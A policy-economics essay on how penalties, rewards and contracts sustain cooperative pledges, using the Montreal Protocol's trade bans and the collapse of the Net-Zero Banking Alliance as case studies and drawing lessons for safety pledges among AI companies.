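Rewards for joining are usually less contentious than penalties for staying out. In the six-firm example, paying each signatory 7.5 would keep all six in at full depth, just as a penalty of 7.5 would. But the reward would cost someone 45 in every period, whereas a penalty that keeps every firm in costs nothing because no firm incurs it. The signatories cannot fund the reward themselves, because their contributions would cancel out what they received.

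Barrett and Dannenberg note that members of a climate agreement could reward one another with lower tariffs, but tariffs are already so low that raising them on outsiders gives much more leverage. Rewarding members with payments also tends to cause disputes over who gets what. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 and decide by majority. If each starts with 100, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on indefinitely.

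A reward works best when it is easy to provide and signatories can keep it from outsiders. Information about attacks on AI systems meets both conditions, but withholding it leaves outsiders' systems less safe, and an accident involving one of them could harm everyone.

Rewards can complement penalties, particularly where some parties cannot afford to comply. Barrett argues that covering developing countries' costs made the Montreal Protocol's threat of sanctions fair, because the sanctions would otherwise have punished countries for being poor.

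### Who could impose a penalty?

A company, a group of companies or a government could penalize AI developers that stay out of a safety pledge. Whoever does it has to meet four conditions:

- It needs leverage. The loss it can inflict has to exceed what the developer gains by staying out, after allowing for anyone else who might supply or buy from the developer instead.
- It has to be willing to act. This is easiest if the penalty pays for itself, as a small tariff can. Otherwise it needs a strong interest in the pledge, or others who share the cost. The supplier a developer depends on most may also earn the most from it, and so be the most reluctant to cut it off.
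- It has to be able to tell who complies, and not just who has signed.
- It needs protection from retaliation. A law might forbid developers to hit back, as Nordhaus proposed for trade, or they might have nothing to hit back with. A cloud provider that also depends on a developer's models, for example, would have to consider what it could lose in return.

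## Did trade restrictions make the Montreal Protocol universal?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country has joined it. It bans members from trading those chemicals with non-members, so people often cite it as proof that trade penalties can get countries to join a treaty. The penalties probably persuaded some exporting countries to join, but most developing countries stayed out until richer ones offered to pay their costs.

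### What members had to give up

The ozone layer is a band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to this layer and destroy its ozone. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that keeps using them can free ride on those that stop.

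The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organization of mostly rich countries, describes the original terms. Members would halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and freeze three halons (fire-fighting chemicals) from 1993. Later meetings required developed countries to give up halons by the end of 1993 and CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals got ten extra years.

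Dugoua (2021) reports that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. The treaty therefore became both broad and deep, which is hard to achieve without some penalty or reward, according to the theory of self-enforcing agreements.

### How the trade bans worked

The penalties are in *Article 4* of the treaty, whose text the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes. They arrived in stages.

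| Measure against outsiders | When it applied |
|---|---|
| Members stop importing CFCs and halons from them | January 1990 |
| Members stop exporting CFCs and halons to them | January 1993 |
| Members stop importing listed products that contain these chemicals | Within a year of May 1992, when the list took effect |
| Members stop importing products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Never: members decided against it in 1993 |

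The product list covered six categories, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, most spray cans and portable fire extinguishers. At first, the export ban applied only to developing-country members, but later amendments extended it to all members.

Another rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. Under the treaty, a country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country with a limit of 80 tons made 100 tons and sold 30 of them to a non-member. Before 1993 its consumption would have been 70 tons, within its limit. From 1993 it would have been 100 tons, so the country would have had to cut production or persuade its customer to join.

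An outsider could avoid the bans without joining if it submitted data and a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the treaty's controls. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions applying this exemption to Colombia in 1992, to Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005, and to seven countries, including Kenya and Ecuador, in 2012. Most of these countries had joined the treaty but had not yet joined one of its amendments. The treaty's current text, published by UNEP, treats a country as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted.

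For outsiders, then, the penalty depended more on what they did than on whether they had signed. Members that broke their promises were treated more gently. When Russia missed its targets in 1996, the other members recommended that it receive international assistance. In 1997 they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system for these chemicals. A country that wanted to keep making CFCs could therefore have joined and cheated, although it would have had to report its figures and explain itself to a committee.

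### Products that carry no trace

In the late 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make many goods that did not contain them, from circuit boards to frozen food. A trade ban on these goods would have hurt non-members far more than a ban on refrigerators. The treaty gave members five years to decide whether the wider ban was feasible.

The protocol's technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense, and could find none on a circuit board cleaned with CFCs. It concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and members dropped the idea.

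Smugglers exploited a similar difficulty by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the treaty's limits did not cover. New and recycled CFCs can be the same substance, so a customs officer would need to know where a cylinder came from as well as what was in it. The OECD review put illegal trade at about 20,000 tons a year.

When the harm comes from how a product is made, inspecting the product may not be enough. A customer can test what an AI model does, for example, but cannot tell from its answers whether the developer protected the weights from theft or ignored an evaluator's objection. Whoever imposes the penalty has to inspect the process or control something the process needs. The Montreal Protocol partly relied on that kind of control. By cutting off the supply of CFCs, its members could affect an outsider's factories regardless of what those factories produced, unless the outsider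 could make its own CFCs.

### From two dozen countries to all of them

The treaty had a minimum participation clause. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The consumption condition mattered more for the trade bans, because it ensured that members made up most of the market from the first day.

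About two dozen countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 early members and says they included all the major producers. By September 1997, 163 countries had joined. The 24 still outside together had about 120 million people and no significant production, and most were newly formed or at war.

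Membership became universal in 2009, when East Timor joined and the treaty had 196 parties. The number has since risen to 198, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the universal membership to the trade provisions. That explanation is doubtful for the last few dozen members, since a country at war may take years to ratify anything. Countries that had a real industry to protect and joined in the early 1990s are more informative cases.

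### South Korea and India

South Korea offers the best evidence that trade mattered. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient and ignored the export ban. Early estimates also suggested that switching to substitutes would cost it far more than it could expect in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD review takes much of this account from Brack's 1996 study of the trade measures.

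The most serious threat to those exports was probably the ban on goods made with CFCs. The members abandoned that ban in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. If fear of the ban decided South Korea's choice, the threat worked even though the ban turned out to be impractical, because a government with so much at stake did not want to risk its being enforced. Relying on such a threat again would be risky, because a company that knows a penalty is unenforceable has no reason to fear it.

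The OECD review lists several other reasons for South Korea to join, including public concern and help with new technology. Large multinational companies had also made clear that they were moving away from CFCs, so a country that stayed out might have ended up with obsolete factories.

India had planned to expand its use of CFCs. Inside Climate News reports that India joined the protocol in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and other countries had promised it payments. This matches the tipping-point theory, in which each new member makes staying out more costly. But India got the money and the market access together, so we cannot tell from its decision how much each mattered.

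Negotiators later disagreed about what the trade bans were for. Some said the main aim was to get every country to join. Others thought this was a side effect, and that the main aim was to stop CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. Few producers did move, but once nearly every country had joined, there were few countries outside the treaty to move to.

### What the timing of ratification can show

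If trade bans drove countries to join, each country that joined should have made others more likely to follow. Free riding would have had the opposite effect, since a country gains less from joining when others are already solving the problem. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled joining as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to ratify, while the benefits of membership grow over time. He used the ratification dates to estimate whether one country's ratification made others more or less likely to ratify, and by how much.

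Even a strong influence would not prove that trade was responsible, because governments also copy their neighbours and substitutes get cheaper as more countries buy them.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested the influence of trade more directly with a correlated probit model, which estimates the probability that each country ratifies while allowing countries' decisions to depend on each other. They found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. They also rejected free riding as a reason for not ratifying and concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did.

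This is the strongest evidence against the trade explanation, but it has two weaknesses. A typical country's largest trading partner was the United States, Japan or a Western European country, and these joined early. If almost every country's main partner was already a member, the data may vary too little to show whether partners' membership had an influence. The test also covers all trade, while the bans affected only some goods. Still, it counts against the idea that most countries joined out of fear for their exports.

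### Would rich countries have acted anyway?

Protecting the ozone layer had enormous benefits. A Dutch and American research team estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without any controls, but that the increase would peak at about 10% around 2060 with the controls members had agreed by 1992. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, some countries, including the United States, would have benefited from acting alone. Such countries have no incentive to free ride, so others don't need to penalize them.

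Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and that national income explained much of the difference between countries. If so, the original treaty merely recorded what its members already wanted to do. But Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that a related 1997 paper by the same economists relied largely on estimated emissions, which overstated the cuts compared with the figures countries reported to UNEP. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions they would expect with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty did have an effect.

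This dispute is mainly about how deep the cuts were in the early years. It doesn't explain why poorer countries joined, even though they had less to spend and skin cancer was rarely their most urgent problem.

Another rival explanation is that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because cheap substitutes were within reach and a powerful company wanted the treaty. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Its CFC patents had expired and profits were low, so it stood to gain from a treaty that forced customers to buy something new.

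Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty right up to the signing and thought it had blocked the deal. Companies revealed few alternatives beforehand, but once the treaty existed they looked again and found far more than they had expected.

Substitutes also differed from what the experts had predicted. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49%. Electronics firms, for instance, found they could clean circuits with water or redesign the process so that the circuits needed no cleaning. Low costs helped the treaty succeed, but they were partly a result of it, because companies had little reason to look for alternatives while CFCs were legal and cheap.

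### Paying developing countries to join

The timing of countries' decisions to join is the hardest evidence to explain by trade restrictions alone. The 1987 treaty already included the trade bans and a ten-year grace period for developing countries, and the first import ban applied from January 1990. Yet apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting of 1990.

At that meeting the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate money. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members added $80 million to cover those two countries. They agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. Membership rose quickly once the fund existed.

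American goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion a year in 1987, so rich countries got broad participation quite cheaply by comparison.

Other treaties suggest that money matters as well. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues found that provisions for assistance have a substantial positive effect on participation.

The grace period also made joining less burdensome for developing countries, which did not have to freeze their CFC consumption until 1999 or end it until 2010. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, while the European Union's fell by 88%. A developing country that joined in 1992 could keep increasing its consumption, receive aid and go on trading. It had little to gain by staying out, so even a modest penalty might have been enough to persuade it to join.

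The OECD review says it is impossible to separate the effects of these factors, but it offers a plausible sequence. The fund brought in India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's population. The market outside the treaty then became so small that almost every other country was better off inside. If this is right, money did more than the trade bans to build the coalition, and the bans were good at completing it once it included most producers and large customers.

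The main reason to think trade restrictions played a larger role is that South Korea joined even though it expected the Multilateral Fund to cover only a small part of its costs.

### Do trade restrictions attract members elsewhere?

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* looks beyond Montreal to 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It uses Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, to relate the number of trade provisions in each agreement to how many countries joined after it took effect and how often members amended it. The basic model adjusts for the agreement's age and for its length in words, which serves as a rough measure of depth.

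Each additional type of trade restriction in an agreement is associated with about 15% more members joining later and 23% more amendments. An agreement of average age and length without trade provisions would attract between six and seven later members, so one type of restriction corresponds to roughly one more. Provisions that encourage trade have no clear effect on later membership or amendments.

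A funding mechanism is associated with about two and a half times as many later members. The difference associated with a single trade restriction is much smaller, though an agreement can contain many restrictions.

These figures are weaker evidence that penalizing outsiders attracts members than they appear. Only 23 of the agreements regulate imports from outsiders, and 32 regulate exports to them. The study's measure of restriction also includes rules such as limits on extracting natural resources, which 618 of the agreements contain. The association between restrictions and new members falls by more than half when the analysis accounts for how many countries each agreement started with. Negotiators may also put trade restrictions into the treaties they care about most, and those treaties might have grown anyway.

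The evidence from individual treaties is mixed. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by non-members' ships, and the shipowners pressed their governments to join. Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that joined. The Basel Convention also bans trade in hazardous waste with non-members, but the United States has never joined. It lets members make separate agreements with non-members if those agreements protect the environment equally well, so a large country can keep trading waste without joining.

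### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 comes close to a natural experiment. It extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, but its bans on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined do not start until 2033, and then only if at least 70 parties have ratified it. Until then, a country can stay out and still buy HFCs from members.

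Around 160 countries had still ratified the amendment by the end of 2024, eight years after its adoption. The original treaty, whose trade bans were in force from 1990, took ten years to reach 163 ratifications. This suggests that a trade ban does not need to be in force to attract broad participation, at least when the treaty already has a working fund, experienced officials and a good reputation.

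The prospect of a ban may still have had some influence. A manufacturer that builds a refrigerator factory expects to use it well into the 2030s, so it has good reason to care about access to future markets. In the United States, the chemical industry and Republican senators urged the first Trump administration to join. They may have worried about exports, or American companies may have had replacements to sell, as DuPont did in the 1980s.

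The countries that have not yet ratified will provide a better test. If most of them ratify in the two or three years before 2033, the approaching trade ban will be the most likely reason. If they keep joining at a steady pace, or ask for the exemption instead, the ban probably matters less than the treaty's admirers think.

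## Why did the Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapse?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a voluntary pledge by banks to reduce the emissions they finance. It began in April 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak and closed in October 2025. American politicians attacked banks for belonging, so the penalties fell on members and not, as under the Montreal Protocol, on outsiders. The six largest American banks left within about a month. The pledge had barely changed how banks lend, so the remaining members had little reason to defend it.

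### What the banks promised

Forty-three banks from 23 countries, with assets of $28.5 trillion, founded the alliance, according to the UN climate office's announcement, *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (UNFCCC, 2021). By July 2021 the members held almost a quarter of the world's banking assets, according to UNEP FI (2021), the UN body that convened the alliance. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) puts the share at over 40% by the spring of 2024. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily.

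A bank that lends to an oil company helps to finance that company's emissions. Each member of the alliance promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Members had 18 months to set targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where they could make the most difference. Within three years the targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, such as coal, cement and transport. Members also had to publish their progress and have an outside body check their targets within four years. Sastry and colleagues describe the alliance as one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, if not the strictest.

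The alliance's rules had two large gaps. First, they covered lending but not underwriting, in which a bank helps a company sell bonds or shares. Canary Media's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance’s carbon commitment* pointed out that banks provide as much fossil-fuel finance through underwriting as through loans. Second, the alliance could remove a bank that failed to report, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear sanction for a bank that reported missing its targets.

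Banks did get some benefit from joining. Sastry and colleagues found that a bank's rating from MSCI, a firm that scores companies on environmental and social matters, rose by more than half a notch after it joined, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA. Higher ratings can attract institutional investors. But in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that the founders' share prices fell by an average of 2% when they joined, and interpreted this as a sign that investors expected the pledge to be costly. Later signings and departures had no significant effect on share prices.

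### How the members left

In early 2024 the members made the pledge stricter by extending it to underwriting. The change needed over half the members to vote and two-thirds of the votes cast to be in favour, and it passed comfortably, according to UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024). Large banks began leaving at the end of that year.

| Date | What happened |
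|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves, then JPMorgan on 7 January; large Canadian banks follow within weeks |
| 15 April 2025 | Members announce looser rules |
| July to early August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | Members begin voting on whether to end the alliance as a membership body |
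| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and JPMorgan left 13 days before he took office (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA*, 2025).

The April vote weakened the pledge. The new rules replaced the 1.5°C goal with "well below 2ºC, striving for 1.5ºC" and turned requirements for setting targets into recommendations, according to the campaign group BankTrack. They also dropped the requirement to include underwriting, which would have taken effect in November 2025. King (2025) reported in *NZBA resets mandate amid high-profile member exits* that 90% of the banks that voted approved the changes.

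This slowed the departures only briefly. In July, HSBC became the first major British bank to leave, and Barclays and UBS followed, according to India CSR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Political Pressure Materialises in Weakening of Net Zero* (2025). Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reports that the alliance still had roughly 120 members when it closed. That is about four-fifths of its peak membership, though the banks that had left included some of the world's largest.

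### Penalties for belonging

In 2022 the attorneys general of 19 Republican-led states began investigating leading American banks, according to a Climate Home report carried by Changemakr Asia. Other inquiries raised concerns about competition and consumer protection. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee criticized financial climate alliances, according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Completes Wall Street's Retreat From Key Cimate Alliance*. Several states threatened to sue, and some restricted financial firms that took part in climate initiatives, according to The Deep Dive (2025).

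The main accusation was that the banks were boycotting the fossil-fuel industry. One bank can refuse to lend to a coal mine for almost any reason, but competitors who agree to refuse together may break antitrust law. Membership was therefore risky even for a bank that had not changed its lending. A bank could reduce the risk by leaving the alliance and keeping its climate targets as its own policy, as the departing banks said they were doing.

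Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that met the standard could avoid the penalties without joining. The banks, by contrast, could avoid the penalty they faced by leaving the alliance, while still keeping to its standard.

None of the American banks officially gave political pressure as its reason for leaving, so the evidence that it drove them out is circumstantial. The large American banks left first and nearly all at once, which fits that explanation. Three much smaller American banks, Amalgamated Bank, Areti Bank and Climate First Bank, were still members after JPMorgan left, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Leaves Net Zero Banking Group, Completing Departure of Major U.S. Banks*. The same antitrust law applied to them, but politicians had less reason to pursue them, and they had less state business to lose.

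The large banks stayed for two years after the 2022 investigation, which is harder to explain. Some American members threatened to leave in September 2022, in a dispute over legal risks and the strict fossil-fuel criteria set by the UN campaign that accredited the alliance. The election probably made the banks think that the threats against them were more likely to turn into action, since Republicans were about to control the federal government as well as many states.

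AI companies could face the same problem if they jointly promised to delay their models. Each company could then reduce its legal risk by leaving and keeping its own safety framework. A promise to hire an auditor carries less legal risk because it does not require competitors to hold back a product. Political sponsorship offers only temporary protection. The banks launched their alliance on the eve of a climate summit called by President Biden, and the largest American members had left before his successor took office.

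### Did the other alliances fall in order of legal risk?

Banks were one part of a larger campaign, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, which Mark Carney launched on the same day as the banking alliance. Insurers, asset managers and asset owners had their own groups.

| Group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Lost many large members in 2023 and disbanded in 2024 |
| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | Suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock left |
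| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Closed in October 2025 |
| Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance | Continued, with changes to its governance |

The order partly fits the idea that the groups most exposed to American officials collapsed first. States regulate insurers directly, and state pension funds are major clients of asset managers. An asset owner, such as a pension fund, mostly invests for its own beneficiaries, so it has fewer customers to lose and competes less with other members. The asset owners also took the legal precaution of changing their governance, which UNEP FI says was partly to make it compatible with regulations in different countries. UNEP FI counted 87 members with $9.2 trillion.

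With only four groups, though, almost any order would fit some explanation. BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager (ESG Dive, 2025), and losing a member that large could have stopped a group whatever its legal position. Exposure to American officials better explains the order within the banking alliance, where American banks left first. It can also explain the departures of HSBC, Barclays and UBS, which do business in the United States, although they stayed for six months after JPMorgan left.

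### Did the pledge change what banks did?

Members' lending to the sectors they had targeted fell by about 20%, but banks outside the alliance reduced theirs just as much, according to a summary of Sastry and colleagues' research by the Swiss organization Alliance Sud.

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's credit registry, which records loans to euro-area firms that owe a bank more than €25,000. The data covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. Members were much bigger, averaging €446 billion in assets against about €30 billion for the others, and they lent a larger share of their money to mining, which includes oil, gas and coal.

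They used a method called triple differences to check how a bank's lending changed after it joined, whether that change was different for firms in the sectors the bank had targeted, and whether the same gap appeared at banks that never joined. In the strictest version, they compared loans from members and non-members to the same firm in the same year. If a steel company wanted to borrow less, its loans from both kinds of bank should fall, so they would not attribute the drop to the pledge.

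The study found no sign that members withdrew from polluters. Its estimates rule out a cut of more than 2.7%, relative to other banks, in members' lending to targeted sectors. Members did not noticeably raise interest rates for firms in those sectors, and they were about three percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to new firms in the sectors they had targeted.

A bank might instead keep lending to a polluter and press it to change. Sastry and colleagues tested this too, using 844 firms whose emissions the EU's carbon market verifies. Firms that borrowed mainly from members did not cut their emissions more than others and were no more likely to set climate targets.

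The study followed firms only until 2023, when the first targets were still seven years away, and it covered euro-area banks but not American ones. It would also miss any influence the alliance had on non-members that copied its standards. But Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues reached a similar result in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments* (2024), using worldwide data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Banks on average moved away from high-emission sectors, with no robust difference between those that had signed climate pledges and those that had not.

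Other climate commitments did affect lending. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied banks that committed between 2015 and 2018 to the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks climate targets. These banks lent less to heavy emitters. Among firms that had borrowed from them, those with emissions one standard deviation higher ended up with about 5.5% less debt. The high-emitting firms shrank and invested less, but their emissions did not fall. Their environmental ratings improved, mostly because they communicated better.

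Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that early commitments were more credible because banks made them before climate pledges were the norm. If so, the banks that committed early probably already meant to change, and a pledge open to everyone would not have the same effect.

Banks achieved more with a narrower promise to stop financing coal. Green and Vallée (2025), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that when banks adopted explicit policies to do this, the affected companies struggled to find other lenders and became more likely to retire their coal plants. They estimate that the policies cut emissions by 0.62 billion tons. It is much easier to see whether a bank has financed a coal plant than whether its whole portfolio is on course for net zero by 2050.

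The most favourable evidence on joint initiatives comes from *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener practices than non-signatories, and firms that borrowed from signatories were more likely to make green investments. Banks with greener practices may be more willing to sign, so this does not show that signing changed them.

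For the large European members, then, the pledge was broad but apparently shallow. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) similarly reports that, by the end, none of the banks it assessed had committed to stop all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

### Free riding, politics or a pledge not worth defending?

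Free riding is a poor explanation for the collapse. If members were restricting their lending no more than other banks, a bank would have saved little by leaving and gained little from the restraint of those that stayed. The incentive to free ride had also existed since 2021, so it cannot explain why six banks left within a month.

A better version of this argument is that some banks may have left before the pledge could start to cost them anything. According to SEJ's *Banking Alliance Aimed At Limiting Fossil Fuel Investments Collapses*, the climate campaigner Allison Fajans-Turner thought banks were "getting cold feet" because detailed transition plans were coming due. The rule on underwriting was also about to take effect. But HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the members had dropped that rule and made target-setting optional, so the approaching cost cannot be the whole explanation.

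Political penalties explain the timing and the American exits, but they explain less well why about 120 remaining members, most of them outside the United States, closed the alliance when they could have continued without the Americans. The weakness of the pledge helps explain that decision. If the members had been gaining much from one another's restraint, they would have lost those gains by closing the alliance. Instead, they could keep their own targets, and the guidance on setting them stayed public. Weakness alone would not have broken the alliance, because staying in is easy when a pledge requires little, but it made the alliance vulnerable once members faced political penalties for belonging.

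### Why looser terms did not save it

Easier terms can help a pledge keep its members, but the six-firm example shows why this may fail when outsiders penalize membership. If each signatory holds back by x, staying is worth

x − x²/2

more than leaving. If belonging to the pledge costs a firm more than this, it leaves.

| Restraint by each signatory | Largest membership penalty a firm will bear |
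|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |

Loosening the terms makes the pledge more stable at first. At a restraint of 2, firms are indifferent between staying and leaving, so any penalty for membership drives them out, but at a restraint of 1 they will tolerate a penalty of 0.5. Loosening the terms further makes the pledge more fragile, because members have less to lose by leaving. The lending studies suggest that the banking alliance was already near the bottom of the table, although better ratings gave its members another reason to stay.

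In that position, looser terms could have helped only by reducing the penalty. Turning requirements into recommendations might have weakened the claim that the banks were acting as a cartel. But their critics objected to the alliance's existence, and a bank could answer them more convincingly by leaving.

The looser terms also drove away a committed member, Triodos, a Dutch bank that favours withdrawing money from polluters. It left on the day the members announced the new rules and said that the rules significantly undermined the alliance's effectiveness, according to Aubineau (2025) of BankTrack. The standard models leave out this reaction, because in them a party leaves to avoid restraint. A bank that uses its membership to show customers that it is serious about the climate may want demanding terms, because it gains little from a pledge that almost any bank could sign.

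## Can AI companies solve the problem with enforceable contracts?

Any bank could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by announcing its departure. If the banks had signed a contract instead, a court could have made those that left pay. Countries rarely have this option, because no court can force a government to keep a promise it wants to abandon, but AI companies could write a pledge as a contract. This would help much more against companies that sign and then cheat than against companies that never sign, and antitrust law may forbid the most useful terms.

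### Why a court does not bring anyone in

The prediction that three firms will sign in the six-firm example already assumes that signatories keep their word. If three firms have signed, a fourth gets 4.5 by signing and 6 by staying out, and perfect enforcement of the contract changes neither payoff.

A contract that binds nobody unless all six firms sign doesn't solve the problem. If one firm refused, the other five would still gain by signing a new contract without it. The firms could try to rule out a smaller deal by promising a charity a huge sum if they made one. But the charity would get nothing if they made no deal, so it would probably accept a modest payment to release them from the promise.

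Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, made this a general objection to the Coase theorem, which says that people will capture every available joint gain if they can bargain without cost and a court will enforce their agreements. Dixit and Olson argued that earlier treatments had missed part of what "voluntary" means, which is that people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

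A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. Six AI firms could build a shared testing laboratory at a cost of 10, and it would be worth 3.5 to each firm, whether or not that firm paid. Each firm decides whether to join the negotiations. The firms that join split the cost equally under a binding contract, and they build the laboratory if its total value to them exceeds its cost.

| Firms at the table | Do they build it? | Payoff to each firm at the table | Payoff to each firm that stays away |
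|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.83 | – |

If exactly three firms attend, none of the six wants to change its decision, and the three build the laboratory. But if sending lawyers costs each firm 0.2, each of the three loses 0.03 by attending, so they stay away. If four firms attended, each would still gain, but any one of them would gain more by staying away and letting the other three build the laboratory. A small cost therefore prevents a joint gain of 11. Dixit and Olson similarly found that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome in their model.

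Even if legal costs were zero, six identical firms would have no obvious way to decide which three should pay. Suppose each attends with the same probability, set so that no firm would gain by changing its own. Each firm then attends about 6% of the time, and the chance that they build the laboratory is about 0.4%. If the laboratory were worth 4 to each firm, that chance would rise to about 9%.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the game in a laboratory. Their subjects fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting the subjects talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

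The power to exclude outsiders does not necessarily help either. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so each gains 8 if they buy it together. But if one family refuses to discuss the purchase, the other buys a cheaper cable and then sells the first family access, because a sale now benefits both. The family that refused gains 10 and the buyer gains 5. An AI company might likewise stay out while others develop safety tools, expecting to buy a licence later.

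*Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, found that two parties always reach an efficient contract under its preferred notion of equilibrium, but that three or more may not if participation is voluntary. A contract between the two leading AI companies is therefore more promising than one for the whole industry, provided that the rest of the industry doesn't matter much.

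### Can a contract with gaps attract more members?

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that a contract that leaves some things out can attract far more members than one that covers everything.

In their model, countries both limit their emissions and invest in green technology. A complete contract covers both, and at most three countries sign it. An incomplete contract covers only emissions. While an incomplete contract lasts, strict limits give each country a reason to invest, because it needs clean energy to replace fossil fuel. Just before the next negotiation, countries have less reason to invest, because a country with plenty of wind farms can cut emissions cheaply and the others will ask it for deeper cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

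The hold-up problem can hurt a free rider. Suppose everyone expects six countries to sign an agreement, but one stays out. If the other five expect it to join soon, they may sign a short agreement and wait, rather than commit to a smaller coalition for good. Because they will renegotiate soon, all five invest little, and the absent country loses the benefit of their investment. Under a complete contract, the five could also sign a short agreement, but they would still invest as agreed, so the absent country would lose less by staying out.

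The six-firm example shows how large this penalty can be. A firm that skips a full-depth pledge of six for one period gains 7.5, as before. Under Battaglini and Harstad's assumptions, it also loses 12.5δ/k because the other firms no longer invest for the group's benefit, where δ is the discount factor and k is the cost of investment relative to the cost of restraint. With δ = 0.9 and k = 1, the loss is 11.25, which exceeds the gain, so the firm stays in the pledge.

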